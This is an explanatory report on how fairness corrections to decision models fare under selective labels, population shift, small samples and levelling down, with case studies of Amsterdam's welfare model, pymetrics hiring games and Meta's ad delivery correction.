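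An employer can look for this kind of bias without fixing any labels by running CVs with randomly assigned ages through the corrected model and comparing selection rates across age groups. Random assignment makes the groups equally qualified on average, so a gap too large to be chance comes from age or from whatever on the CV reveals it.

### Applicants whose outcome nobody knows

A lender has no repayment records for the people it refused, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem. Suppose 100 majority and 100 minority applicants would repay a loan. In each group, half have a long credit history and half a short one. In the past, the lender's officers gave loans to all of them except 40 minority applicants with short histories. A new model approves everyone with a long history and refuses everyone with a short one.

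| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 100 | 100 |
| Of whom received a loan in the past | 100 | 60 |
| Model approves, among those past borrowers | 50 (50%) | 50 (83%) |
| Model approves, among all who would repay | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) |

The model approves creditworthy people in both groups at the same rate, but the loan records make it seem to favour the minority. To equalise the rates in those records, a modeller might approve two thirds of the majority applicants with short histories. The test then shows a rate of 83 per cent for both groups, but the true rate is 83 per cent for the majority and 50 per cent for the minority. The correction has therefore created a bias against the minority, the group the officers used to turn away.

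Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, proved that a corrected model can pass its tests and still be biased under fairly general conditions, and estimated the size of the remaining bias in police data. New York's stop-and-frisk records show who carried a weapon, but only among people the police stopped. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on these records to decide whom to search, and set its thresholds to target 11 per cent of the innocent people in each racial group. They then reweighted the records to match the city's residents by race and police precinct. With the same thresholds, the model would target 11 per cent of innocent white residents, 14 per cent of innocent Black residents and 20 per cent of innocent white Hispanic residents. If officers stop innocent people from one group on slight suspicion, the records contain many harmless-looking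 people from that group, and a threshold that flags 11 per cent of them will flag a larger share of the group's other innocent members.

The estimate assumes that within each race and precinct, the people police stopped resemble those they didn't. That is doubtful, since officers choose whom to stop.

A lender that keeps its refused applications can reweight in the same way. In the example, each of the ten minority borrowers with short histories would count five times, which gives the correct rate of 50 per cent. This fails if the officers chose those ten for reasons that aren't in the file. Lenders also use *reject inference*, which fills in the missing outcomes with estimates. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that most fairness methods don't adjust for the missing outcomes. The most reliable test is to lend to a small random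 sample of the applicants the model would refuse and see who repays, although the lender will lose money on some of them.

### When the population changes

A correction fits the population in the training data, and that population can change. Suppose a welfare model flags 60 per cent of claims with errors and 10 per cent of correct claims, in both groups. If 20 per cent of claims in each group contain an error, it flags 0.6 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 20 per cent of each group's claims. Then a new rule about irregular wages raises the share of claims with errors in group A to 50 per cent. The unchanged model now flags 0.6 × 50 + 0.1 × 50 = 35 per cent of claims in group A and still 20 per cent in group B.

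The error rates in this example stay equal. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that this holds generally if only the groups' base rates change and people with the same outcome look the same to the model as before. An office that has equalised selection rates therefore has to watch for changes in base rates, while one that has equalised error rates is more at risk from changes in how the features relate to outcomes. Both kinds of change can happen at once, and new gaps appeared when Amsterdam piloted its corrected welfare model.

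In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, with and without corrections. On other X-rays from the same source, the corrections could close large gaps between groups of patients with little loss of accuracy. They then tested the models on images from Spain, Vietnam and other parts of the United States. In five of the 16 combinations they compared of a diagnosis and a characteristic such as age or race, the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have the largest gaps elsewhere. In three more, the results in Boston were little help in predicting the results elsewhere.

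An uncorrected model was trained in California to recognise healthy X-rays, and there it wrongly declared ill women and ill men healthy about equally often. On the Boston images, a gap opened because the rate of this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men. Among the corrections, adversarial training held up best on average.

Gaps can also develop over time in one health system. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on US veterans' operations from 2013 to predict death, pneumonia and readmission to hospital, then tracked the models' performance to 2023, across 1.7 million operations in all. The gap in accuracy between men and women widened for all three outcomes. Recalibrating the models whenever their overall predictions worsened brought the gap for readmission back to about its original size, slowed its growth for death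 and made no difference for pneumonia. In the pneumonia model, the gap in calibration between men and women narrowed because calibration got worse for men. Recalibration improved calibration for men, which kept that gap wider. None of these models had a fairness correction, but a corrected model would face the same changes in patients and care.

*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* reports that in models predicting prolonged opioid use, differences in outcomes between populations can distort thresholds and lead to unequal benefits.

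A hospital can detect such problems by testing the model on its own recent patients, separately for each group, before using it and at intervals afterward. The review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* adds that good results on another institution's past records don't show how a model will behave in use.

### Gaps measured on few people

Suppose a lender tests a corrected model on 5,000 majority and 50 minority borrowers who repaid their loans. The model would have refused 20 per cent of each, so the measured gap is zero. The 95 per cent margin of error for a gap between two rates r₁ and r₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ people, is approximately

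1.96 × √[r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂].

Here the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16/5,000 + 0.16/50) = 0.11. The true gap could easily be 11 points in either direction, so the model might refuse 31 per cent of creditworthy minority applicants. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 minority borrowers. The lender would need about 800 to shrink the margin to 3 points.

The reliability of a bias test depends on the number of people in the relevant category, which can be tiny even in a large dataset. The first test by Davis and colleagues covered about 34,000 operations, but few of the patients were women, and very few of those women died. The share of deaths the model caught was 9 percentage points higher among women than among men, with a confidence interval from 23 points lower to 22 points higher. *Reducing demographic bias in biomedical machine learning for cancer detection*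 tests a correction for a blood test on 68 African American patients, of whom three had cancer. In this group, the uncorrected model ranked a patient with cancer above a patient without cancer 75 per cent of the time. The confidence interval ran from 27 to 100 per cent, so the model's ranking could have been anything from worse than chance to perfect.

Many reports say only that a gap "is not significant", a result that is almost guaranteed with so few people. It is better to set the largest acceptable gap in advance, say 5 points, and pass the model only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. The lender's model would fail this test, and the lender would have to pool several years of records or collect more data on minority borrowers.

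### Equality by making one group worse off

A correction can also close a gap by treating the better-served group worse, which critics call *levelling down*. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with a model that decides who needs monitoring for lung cancer. Suppose it catches 80 of 100 future cancers among white patients and 60 of 100 among Black patients. The hospital flags more Black patients with borderline scores and now catches 70 of their cancers, but flagging still more would cause too many false alarms. The hospital could close the remaining gap by no longer flagging some borderline white patients, so that the model catches only 70 of their cancers too. Ten more white patients would then have an undetected cancer, and no Black patient would be better off.

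Correction software changes decisions in both groups because modellers set it to find the most accurate model that meets an equality condition. Changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. Raising only the worse-served group would mean changing decisions that are more certain, which would reduce accuracy more.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran slightly modified introductory examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap between men and women shrank partly because results got worse for the sex that had been doing better. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern across 44 tasks. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove the losses were needless. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that, in a live system, Meta's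 correction reduced the disparities it targeted but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities such as jobs.

Some losses are unavoidable when resources are limited. If a hospital can monitor only 100 patients, each place it gives to a Black patient leaves one fewer for everyone else. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates these losses from avoidable ones. The objection to causing losses is therefore much stronger for diagnoses, which a hospital can give to any number of people, than for job vacancies, which are limited.

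Defenders of equality measures also reply that they never meant equality to be the only goal. In philosophy, levelling down is an objection to *strict egalitarianism*, the view that only equality matters. Few egalitarians hold that view, and most also care how well off people are. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) treats equality measures as a check for structural injustice between groups, not as a complete theory of justice. Mittelstadt and colleagues, like Narayanan, accept the measures as warnings but object to using them to choose a model.

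An alternative to equal rates is a minimum rate for every group. *OxonFair* (2024), a toolkit, lets a modeller require that the model catch at least 70 per cent of cases in each group. A minimum on its own can leave a wide gap between groups, for example 70 per cent in one and 95 per cent in another. Somebody also has to decide how high the minimum should be, and setting it at 100 per cent could mean sending everyone for a scan. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines the two ideas by aiming for equal rates without letting the correction push any group below its own minimum.

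Levelling down is easy to detect if the modeller reports each group's rate before and after the correction. In the cancer example, a report that gives only the gap would not reveal it, because the gap improves from 20 points to zero.

### Choices in the evaluation

A test result can also depend on whom the evaluator counts, how they group people and which threshold they use. Suppose a lender's model automatically refuses incomplete applications, which make up 10 per cent of applications from the majority group and 40 per cent of those from the minority group. It approves 60 per cent of the complete applications in each group. If the evaluator drops records with missing data, as is common, the impact ratio is 1. If they include everyone, the approval rates are 54 and 36 per cent, and the ratio is 0.67. Simson (2026), in *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability*,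 reports that fairness researchers often drop whole populations from their data and don't document how they prepared it.

Combining groups can also hide a gap. Suppose a model approves 60 per cent of the majority, 90 per cent of one minority and 30 per cent of another minority of the same size. The two minorities' combined approval rate is 60 per cent, so comparing them as one group with the majority shows no gap. Pooling the jobs of pymetrics's clients hid failures in a similar way.

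How well a correction appears to work can depend on the threshold for flagging patients. *Preparing for the bedside* prepared a postpartum depression model for use in a health system, and the improvement from correcting it was clearer at a threshold of 0.3 than at 0.2 or 0.4. The corrected model had more equal error rates, but in the medical centre's own data it still didn't flag white and non-white patients equally often.

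In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) measured how much a model's fairness score depends on how it is evaluated. They built 61,440 models that predict whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance, and evaluated each in 28 ways. The evaluations compared white people with everyone else or treated each racial group separately, kept or dropped certain groups, and used all the data or only a part, such as Los Angeles or US citizens. The fairness score was the largest gap between groups in true or false positive rates, from 0 for perfect equality to 1. For 94.5 per cent of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9 across the 28 evaluations. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 in the main evaluation and 0 in another.

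These swings are probably larger than most auditors would see, because the measure takes the worst gap between any two groups and the smallest racial group made up 0.01 per cent of the data. In a group of two or three people, a rate of 0 or 100 per cent is likely by chance. But the result still shows how easily a company could make a biased model look fair by choosing the evaluation afterwards.

Simson and colleagues recommend running every plausible evaluation and reporting all the results, which they call a *multiverse analysis*. If a model looks fair in only a few of them, the auditor can identify which choice makes the difference and ask whether it is justified. An organisation can also commit to one evaluation before seeing any results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial.

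## What happened when corrected models were put to use?

Amsterdam's welfare office, the hiring-software company pymetrics and Meta each corrected a decision model for bias and then used it on real people. Outsiders could later check how each model treated different groups.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When an Amsterdam resident applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and passes doubtful ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes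 Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The city took many precautions. Smart Check used 15 features, such as past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which largely adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff could see what raised an applicant's score. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. According to *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, one employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, another investigated it, and a third decided whether to pay the benefit.

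The people the model would screen were less convinced. The Participation Council, a 15-member body of welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard of the plan in autumn 2021. Its criticism led the city to use fewer features and drop age. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the project, because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and the council considered the model disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected, but the city went ahead.

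The city measured fairness by the false positive share, the percentage of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought the false discovery rate measured efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also practical to calculate, because a city needs to check only the flagged applications.

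The modellers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations and tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the flagged applications again, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
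|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (flagged) | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants were 29 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, by the city's measure. The selection rate and false positive rate also point to bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the false discovery rate points to bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often wrong. People with a non-Western nationality fared worst, with a false positive share nearly twice that of people with a Western nationality. Men were 14 per cent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

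The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch applicants more often.

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, using a version of the reweighing method described earlier. Among applicants whose files had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. It did the reverse among applicants whose files had not deserved investigation. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

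The city then used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications between June and August 2023, though the register entry says the pilot ran from April to July. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations than the caseworkers' own decisions had, but the share that found errors was not noticeably larger. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

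### Was the reversal due to chance?

Lighthouse Reports gives no significance test for the 22 per cent difference, but a rough calculation is possible. If 800 men and 800 women applied during the pilot and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, it wrongly flagged 12.2 per cent of the women. The z statistic would then be 1.4, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so chance could explain the gap. With the same number of applicants, the gap would be significant only if the model wrongly flagged at least 18 per cent of the men. That is possible, since the original model wrongly flagged 14 to 18 per cent of applicants in the earlier test and the pilot produced many wrong flags. But the city compared several groups, which makes it more likely that at least one gap looks large by chance.

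Most of the gaps changed direction in the pilot, which is harder to dismiss than a single reversal. But the reversals are not independent, because the groups overlap. For example, if the share of women was higher among Dutch applicants than among other applicants, a bias against Dutch applicants would also show up as a bias against women.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have been about long enough. If the true rates were 10 and 12.2 per cent, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and at the pilot's pace it would have taken roughly a year to receive that many. Stopping was still defensible, because more testing would have meant continuing to investigate people with a model that the city could not show to be fair.

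If the reversal was real, the correction may have contributed to it. Reweighting made the model more likely to flag Western applicants and less likely to flag non-Western ones. The size of this adjustment suited the past investigations, in which more than half the files had deserved investigation, but it may have been too large for the wider welfare population, of which caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent. This explanation works less well for men and women, since the city had not reweighted by sex.

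The excess investigations are easier to explain. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold score of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants and that the city could easily have raised it. The training labels were another weakness, since they reflected investigators' subjective judgments about which files deserved investigation, as the city admitted.

Nobody can say whether the pilot treated people more or less equally than caseworkers would have. Lighthouse reports that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left no comparison group, although the Pulitzer Center reports that a caseworker reviewed the same applications alongside the model. Amsterdam has since gone back to caseworkers. It has measured their bias but not corrected it, and has postponed a promised report on that bias several times.

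### Does narrowing one gap always widen another?

After the reweighting, the gap in false positives shrank but the gap in false discovery rates grew. Lighthouse Reports calls this mathematically guaranteed and says that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

The conflict between fairness measures was real in Amsterdam. A model that flags fewer non-Dutch applicants usually drops its least certain flags first, so a larger share of the remaining flags is right, and the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants, already the lower of the two, falls further. But the impossibility results allow a more accurate model to narrow one gap without widening another, as the earlier payroll example showed. In Amsterdam, such a model could have narrowed all the gaps. The city's figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones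 deserved investigation. Suppose a more accurate model rightly flags 39 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants and 33 per cent of all Dutch applicants, and wrongly flags 8 per cent of each group.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Gap in points | Gap in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 47% | 41% | 6 | 18.5 |
| False positive share | 8% | 8% | 0 | 4.0 |
| False positive rate | 19.9% | 15.1% | 4.8 | 18.0 |
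| False negative rate | 34.7% | 29.8% | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| False discovery rate | 17.0% | 19.5% | 2.5 | 6.3 |

Every gap is narrower than before, although the base rates still differ. The city may not have had the data to build such a model. Reweighting adds no information about applicants, so it mostly moves errors from one group to another. Better features or more reliable labels can remove errors.

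Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting by nationality widened that gap. The city had not checked for this effect. Correcting for one characteristic can also worsen bias on another, though this is not inevitable.

### The hiring games of pymetrics

The company pymetrics sells employers a way to choose whom to interview. Applicants play short online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and trust. For each job, the company trains a model on the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff, typically high performers, and a comparison group from pymetrics' database. The model then recommends applicants who play like the successful employees. Such a model can easily repeat the patterns in an employer's past hiring, so pymetrics promised that every model would satisfy the four-fifths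 rule before an employer used it.

To correct a model, a data scientist tried different sets of features, looking for a version that predicted well and had a small gap between groups. The test used a reference group of past players, typically more than 10,000, who had stated their sex and race, with equal numbers from each group. The lowest group pass rate had to be at least 80 per cent of the highest, whether the model passed the top half of players or only the top 30 per cent. If no model met the standard, the company could ask the employer to choose different staff as examples, or abandon the model.

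In 2020, pymetrics paid Northeastern University to audit this process. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues write in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that, to protect their independence, the university received the money as a grant before it delivered any results, and the researchers kept the right to publish. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper but did not write or change the audit's methods or results.

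The researchers read the code and confirmed that it calculated the impact ratio correctly and did not use race or sex to train models. They also tested whether an employer could get a biased model by supplying manipulated data, such as game results from a single type of employee. The software either found a model that met the rule or approved none. However, they found that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading an untested model. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the researchers thought reasonable.

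In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, their report to the company, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit. The audit did not cover whether the games predict job performance, how the models treated combinations of race and sex, or the annual checks pymetrics said it ran on models in use. The auditors also warned that they could not tell whether the reference group resembled the people who would apply for a given job.

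### What the models did with real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues later obtained pymetrics' records for December 2018 to December 2022, covering 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions pooled together, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, so pymetrics passes the four-fifths rule.

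The result is worse when positions are examined individually. The researchers had enough data on Black applicants to test 772 positions, and 82 of these (10.62 per cent) had an adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. Without the correction for testing many positions, the figure would be 136. This adverse impact occurred in 16.7 per cent of computing and mathematical positions but only 3.1 per cent of sales positions. For Asian applicants, 5.32 per cent of all tested positions had an adverse impact.

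The affected positions received 25.87 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. This figure counts applications, many of them successful, so it is not the share of Black applicants whom the models screened out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives it as 26 per cent of Black "applicants", but the share of Black applicants who applied to at least one affected position was 30.70 per cent.

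If Black applicants to the affected positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. This shortfall, the best measure of the harm, is 7.45 per cent of all applications from Black applicants and 29 per cent of those they sent to the affected positions.

These figures probably understate the problem, because most applicants had not stated their race and the researchers could test for effects on Black applicants in fewer than half of the positions. Pymetrics had told its auditors in 2020 that over 75 per cent of players filled in its demographic survey. Both response rates can be correct, because employers decided whether pymetrics could give their applicants the survey.

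Some of the 82 positions may also be false alarms, because the significance test checks only whether the groups' rates differ, not whether the true ratio is below 0.8. Suppose a model would in the long run recommend 60 per cent of white applicants and 51 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.85. With 1,200 white and 300 Black applicants, the measured ratio will still fall below 0.8 about one time in six, and the gap will then be significant. Chance also causes some positions with a true ratio below 0.8 to be missed.

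Chance variation in the reference group is unlikely to be the main reason that models that had passed the test failed in use. If the group contained 2,000 people from each of five racial groups, the margin of error for the gap between two groups was about 3 percentage points, while a ratio below 0.8 usually means a gap of 10 points or more. Chance could cause a model that had barely passed to fail, but it could not produce a large failure. A more likely explanation, which the auditors had warned about, is that applicants for a particular job differ from past players in general. For example, both Black and white applicants for an engineering job may play the games differently from players of the same race in the database.

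The annual checks should have caught such models. Wilson and colleagues report that pymetrics promised to retire any model that failed with real applicants and train a new one, but they did not audit whether it did. The later data don't show this either, because a position counts as affected even if pymetrics replaced its model halfway through. The data also don't show whom employers hired, or whether the company could have found a fairer model that was just as useful.

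### Repeated rejection by one vendor's models

At pymetrics, applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and the company used the stored results for each new application. Its models included 42 that served more than one employer, so an applicant rejected by one of these at one employer would also be rejected at any other employer that used the same model.

Bommasani and colleagues found that 10 per cent of people who applied to four positions were rejected for all of them. The models rejected 41.8 per cent of applications on average, so if the rejections had been independent, the figure would have been roughly 0.418⁴, or 3 per cent. Only 522 people submitted ten applications, and 4 per cent of them, about 20 people, were rejected every time.

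The researchers had pymetrics score 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 models to find out whether anyone would be rejected by all of them. Each applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 models. But people don't apply for every job, so the researchers also simulated applications to jobs that had applicants in common with the ones each person had really applied for. A person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the models' judgements had been independent.

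To test whether applicants are rejected repeatedly because one vendor serves many employers, the researchers used the experiment with about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies as a comparison. Repeated rejection there was no more common than independent decisions would predict. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters had made their fictitious candidates about equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who never spoke to each other would agree to some extent about the weakest. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of how good the applicants were. The shared models and stored game results certainly cause some repeated rejections, but the data cannot show how many.

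### Meta's adverts for housing, jobs and credit

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an advert, and Meta's algorithms select which of those people are shown it. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that these algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics when they delivered housing adverts. According to the Justice Department's summary of the settlement, which a court approved the same month, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. Meta later voluntarily applied the system to job and credit adverts in the United States.

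The goal is that the people who see an advert should resemble the people who could have seen it. Meta measures the difference as

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − actual share|.

"Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning. Suppose men make up 45 per cent of the eligible audience and women 55 per cent, but men receive 30 per cent of the advert's showings on Facebook and women 70 per cent. The variance is ½ × (15 + 15) = 15 per cent, so 15 per cent of the showings would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. Both shares count showings, not people, so a group that spends less time on Facebook has a smaller eligible share.

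The correction adjusts bids in the auctions that decide which adverts a user sees. Each advert's value is the advertiser's bid times the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. Suppose a housing advert has a bid of 2, a quality score of 0.01 and an estimated 0.03 chance of a response from a certain user. Its value is 0.07, so it loses to a rival with 0.08. If the advert has so far reached too few people like this user, the system may multiply the bid by 1.25, which raises the value to 0.085 and wins the auction. The system can also lower bids for people whose group is over-represented. It estimates race from surname and postcode, and it keeps measuring and adjusting while the advert runs. The part that changes the bids does not receive any individual's race or sex.

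The settlement required an outside reviewer. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse and, with the Justice Department's consent, paid it to check Meta's figures every four months. The targets set the share of housing adverts that must stay within a variance of 10 per cent, and they became stricter over time. The first two rows below come from an early Guidehouse report and the third from a later one, all for adverts with at least 300 showings.

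| | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, early report | 80.6% | 87.6% |
| Estimated race, early report | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Estimated race, later report | 80.1% | 81.3% |

Guidehouse again confirmed that Meta had met its targets for May to August 2024. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) presents the first such confirmation as an important step towards fairness. But Guidehouse only recalculated the results from data Meta supplied. It could not check whether the data were right and received no information on what the correction cost.

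### The outside test of Meta's system

Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the correction themselves in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Advertisers must declare housing adverts, and doing so switches the correction on. The researchers bought 36 pairs of identical adverts and declared only one of each pair as housing. The adverts were actually for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ran for one day at $20, to an audience drawn from North Carolina's voter records with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

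The variance by race exceeded 10 per cent in all 18 tests without the correction, but with it was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. The variance by sex needed little correction, because it was already below 5 per cent for 15 of 18 adverts.

This is good evidence that the system makes delivery more uniform, but weaker evidence that it meets the settlement's standard. The researchers could not see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so they estimated them from the average audience of the corrected adverts. Corrected adverts tend to lie close to their own average, so this test would not have revealed whether the system aimed at the wrong share every time.

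Imana and colleagues also found that corrected adverts reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and that reaching 1,000 people cost 12 per cent more. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups saw less of the advert, an example of the levelling down described earlier. The higher bids seem the likely cause, since a fixed budget then buys fewer showings.

Meta could probably have avoided much of this loss. The researchers also split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This nearly always reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Housing advertisers could not do this themselves, because the settlement forbids Meta to let them target by protected characteristics. Meta would have to split the budget for them using its own estimates of race. That would use race more openly than changing bids in the background,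 so it might also meet legal objections.

The settlement's wording allowed results that few people would call fair. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, an advert counts as perfectly balanced when 200 men see it once each and one woman sees it 200 times. The targets also treat every advert alike, however many people see it. In a sample of 2024 political adverts, the 19 per cent shown most often accounted for 79 per cent of all showings. If housing adverts are similar, Meta could meet a target of correcting 81 per cent of adverts and still leave most showings uncorrected. There is no evidence that it did so, but the reviewer did not check. Upturn's *Minimum Standards and an Evaluation of Meta’s Variance Reduction System* (2025) restates the evaluation for lawyers and regulators to help them negotiate better terms in future.

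### Job and credit adverts

The correction was much weaker where no legal target applied. Imana and colleagues ran the hair advert with three declarations. Its audience was 43 to 44 per cent Black when it was declared as housing, and 55 to 60 per cent Black when it was declared as a job or credit advert, not far from the 60 to 65 per cent with no correction. The variance stayed above the 10 per cent limit for housing. This result rests on one advert and three audiences. Meta has not published its limits for jobs and credit, but the result is what one would expect if they were looser than the limit for housing.

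Two European equality bodies ruled on Meta's job adverts in 2025. In February, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook discriminated by sex in delivering job adverts, because it showed them mainly to the sex stereotypically associated with each job. In October, France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion and called the practice indirect discrimination. Neither body can fine Meta, and their findings are not binding as a court judgment would be. Meta had not extended its working American correction to these countries, although users there faced the same problem, so the rulings are not evidence that the correction fails.

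The court's oversight of the US settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the housing targets or pay anyone to check them.

### What held and what failed

Meta's housing correction is the only one of the three that held up in use on the measure it was designed for, and the only one that measured the gap during use and kept adjusting. Amsterdam and pymetrics corrected their models against past records or past players, then applied them to different people. A correction that responds to live results can follow a changing population if the organisation knows or can estimate which groups people belong to and learns the results quickly. Meta knows within hours who has seen an advert. Amsterdam learned whether a flag was right only after an investigation, and an employer may need years to learn whether it rejected a good applicant.

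Legal pressure may matter as much as the method. Meta used the same basic system for all three kinds of advert, and the test found a strong correction only for housing, where a court could enforce the target. Amsterdam had no such legal duty, but it had promised to stop if the model proved biased, and it kept that promise. Pymetrics' public promise concerned testing before use, and its models generally passed.

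A corrected model that succeeds on the chosen measure also may not benefit the people concerned. Housing adverts reached a more balanced audience, but probably a smaller one, and nobody has measured whether more Black families found a home. The pymetrics study counted recommendations rather than hires. Only the researchers in Amsterdam came close to measuring the burden of needless investigations, and the corrected model there increased it.

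Three cases are too few to show how often corrections fail in use, and very few others are documented. Bommasani and colleagues describe their study as the first of a vendor's real hiring recommendations across several employers, and Imana and colleagues describe theirs as the first independent test of Meta's correction on real adverts. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* notes that journalists have independently scrutinised few systems built on principles of responsible AI.

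The documented cases are also unusual because Amsterdam and pymetrics opened their records voluntarily, which organisations with more to hide are less likely to do. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Openness can also harm those who choose it, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

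## What do people do to a model's bias when they make the final decision?

Amsterdam's Smart Check only flagged applications, and municipal employees decided what to do about them. Most decision models work this way. A judge, caseworker or recruiter sees a score or recommendation and then decides, so the gap in outcomes between groups depends partly on how they respond to the model. Their response can undo a correction to the model or reduce a bias that nobody has corrected.

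### Why a blind score can leave more bias

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) analyses a decision-maker who starts with an exaggerated belief about a group but is willing to learn from a prediction. It compares predictions that use group membership with predictions that leave it out.

Suppose several loan applicants have identical files, and a loan officer estimates what share of the loan each will repay. On average, majority applicants with this file repay 86 per cent and minority applicants 82 per cent, but the officer believes the figures are 90 and 70. A model that does not use ethnicity predicts 84 per cent for both groups, because the past records contain equal numbers from each. The officer gives the model's prediction and her own belief equal weight.

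| Estimated share paid back | Majority | Minority | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without ethnicity | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| Model with ethnicity | 86 | 82 | 4 |
| Officer alone | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Officer who sees the model without ethnicity | 92 | 72 | 20 |
| Officer who sees the model with ethnicity | 88 | 76 | 12 |

If the model made the decisions, leaving out ethnicity would remove the gap. But the officer learns from the blind prediction only that applicants with this file are better on average than she thought, so she raises her estimates for both groups by 2 points and still believes they differ by 20. The prediction that uses ethnicity contradicts that belief directly, so her gap shrinks to 12 points and her estimates for both groups become more accurate.

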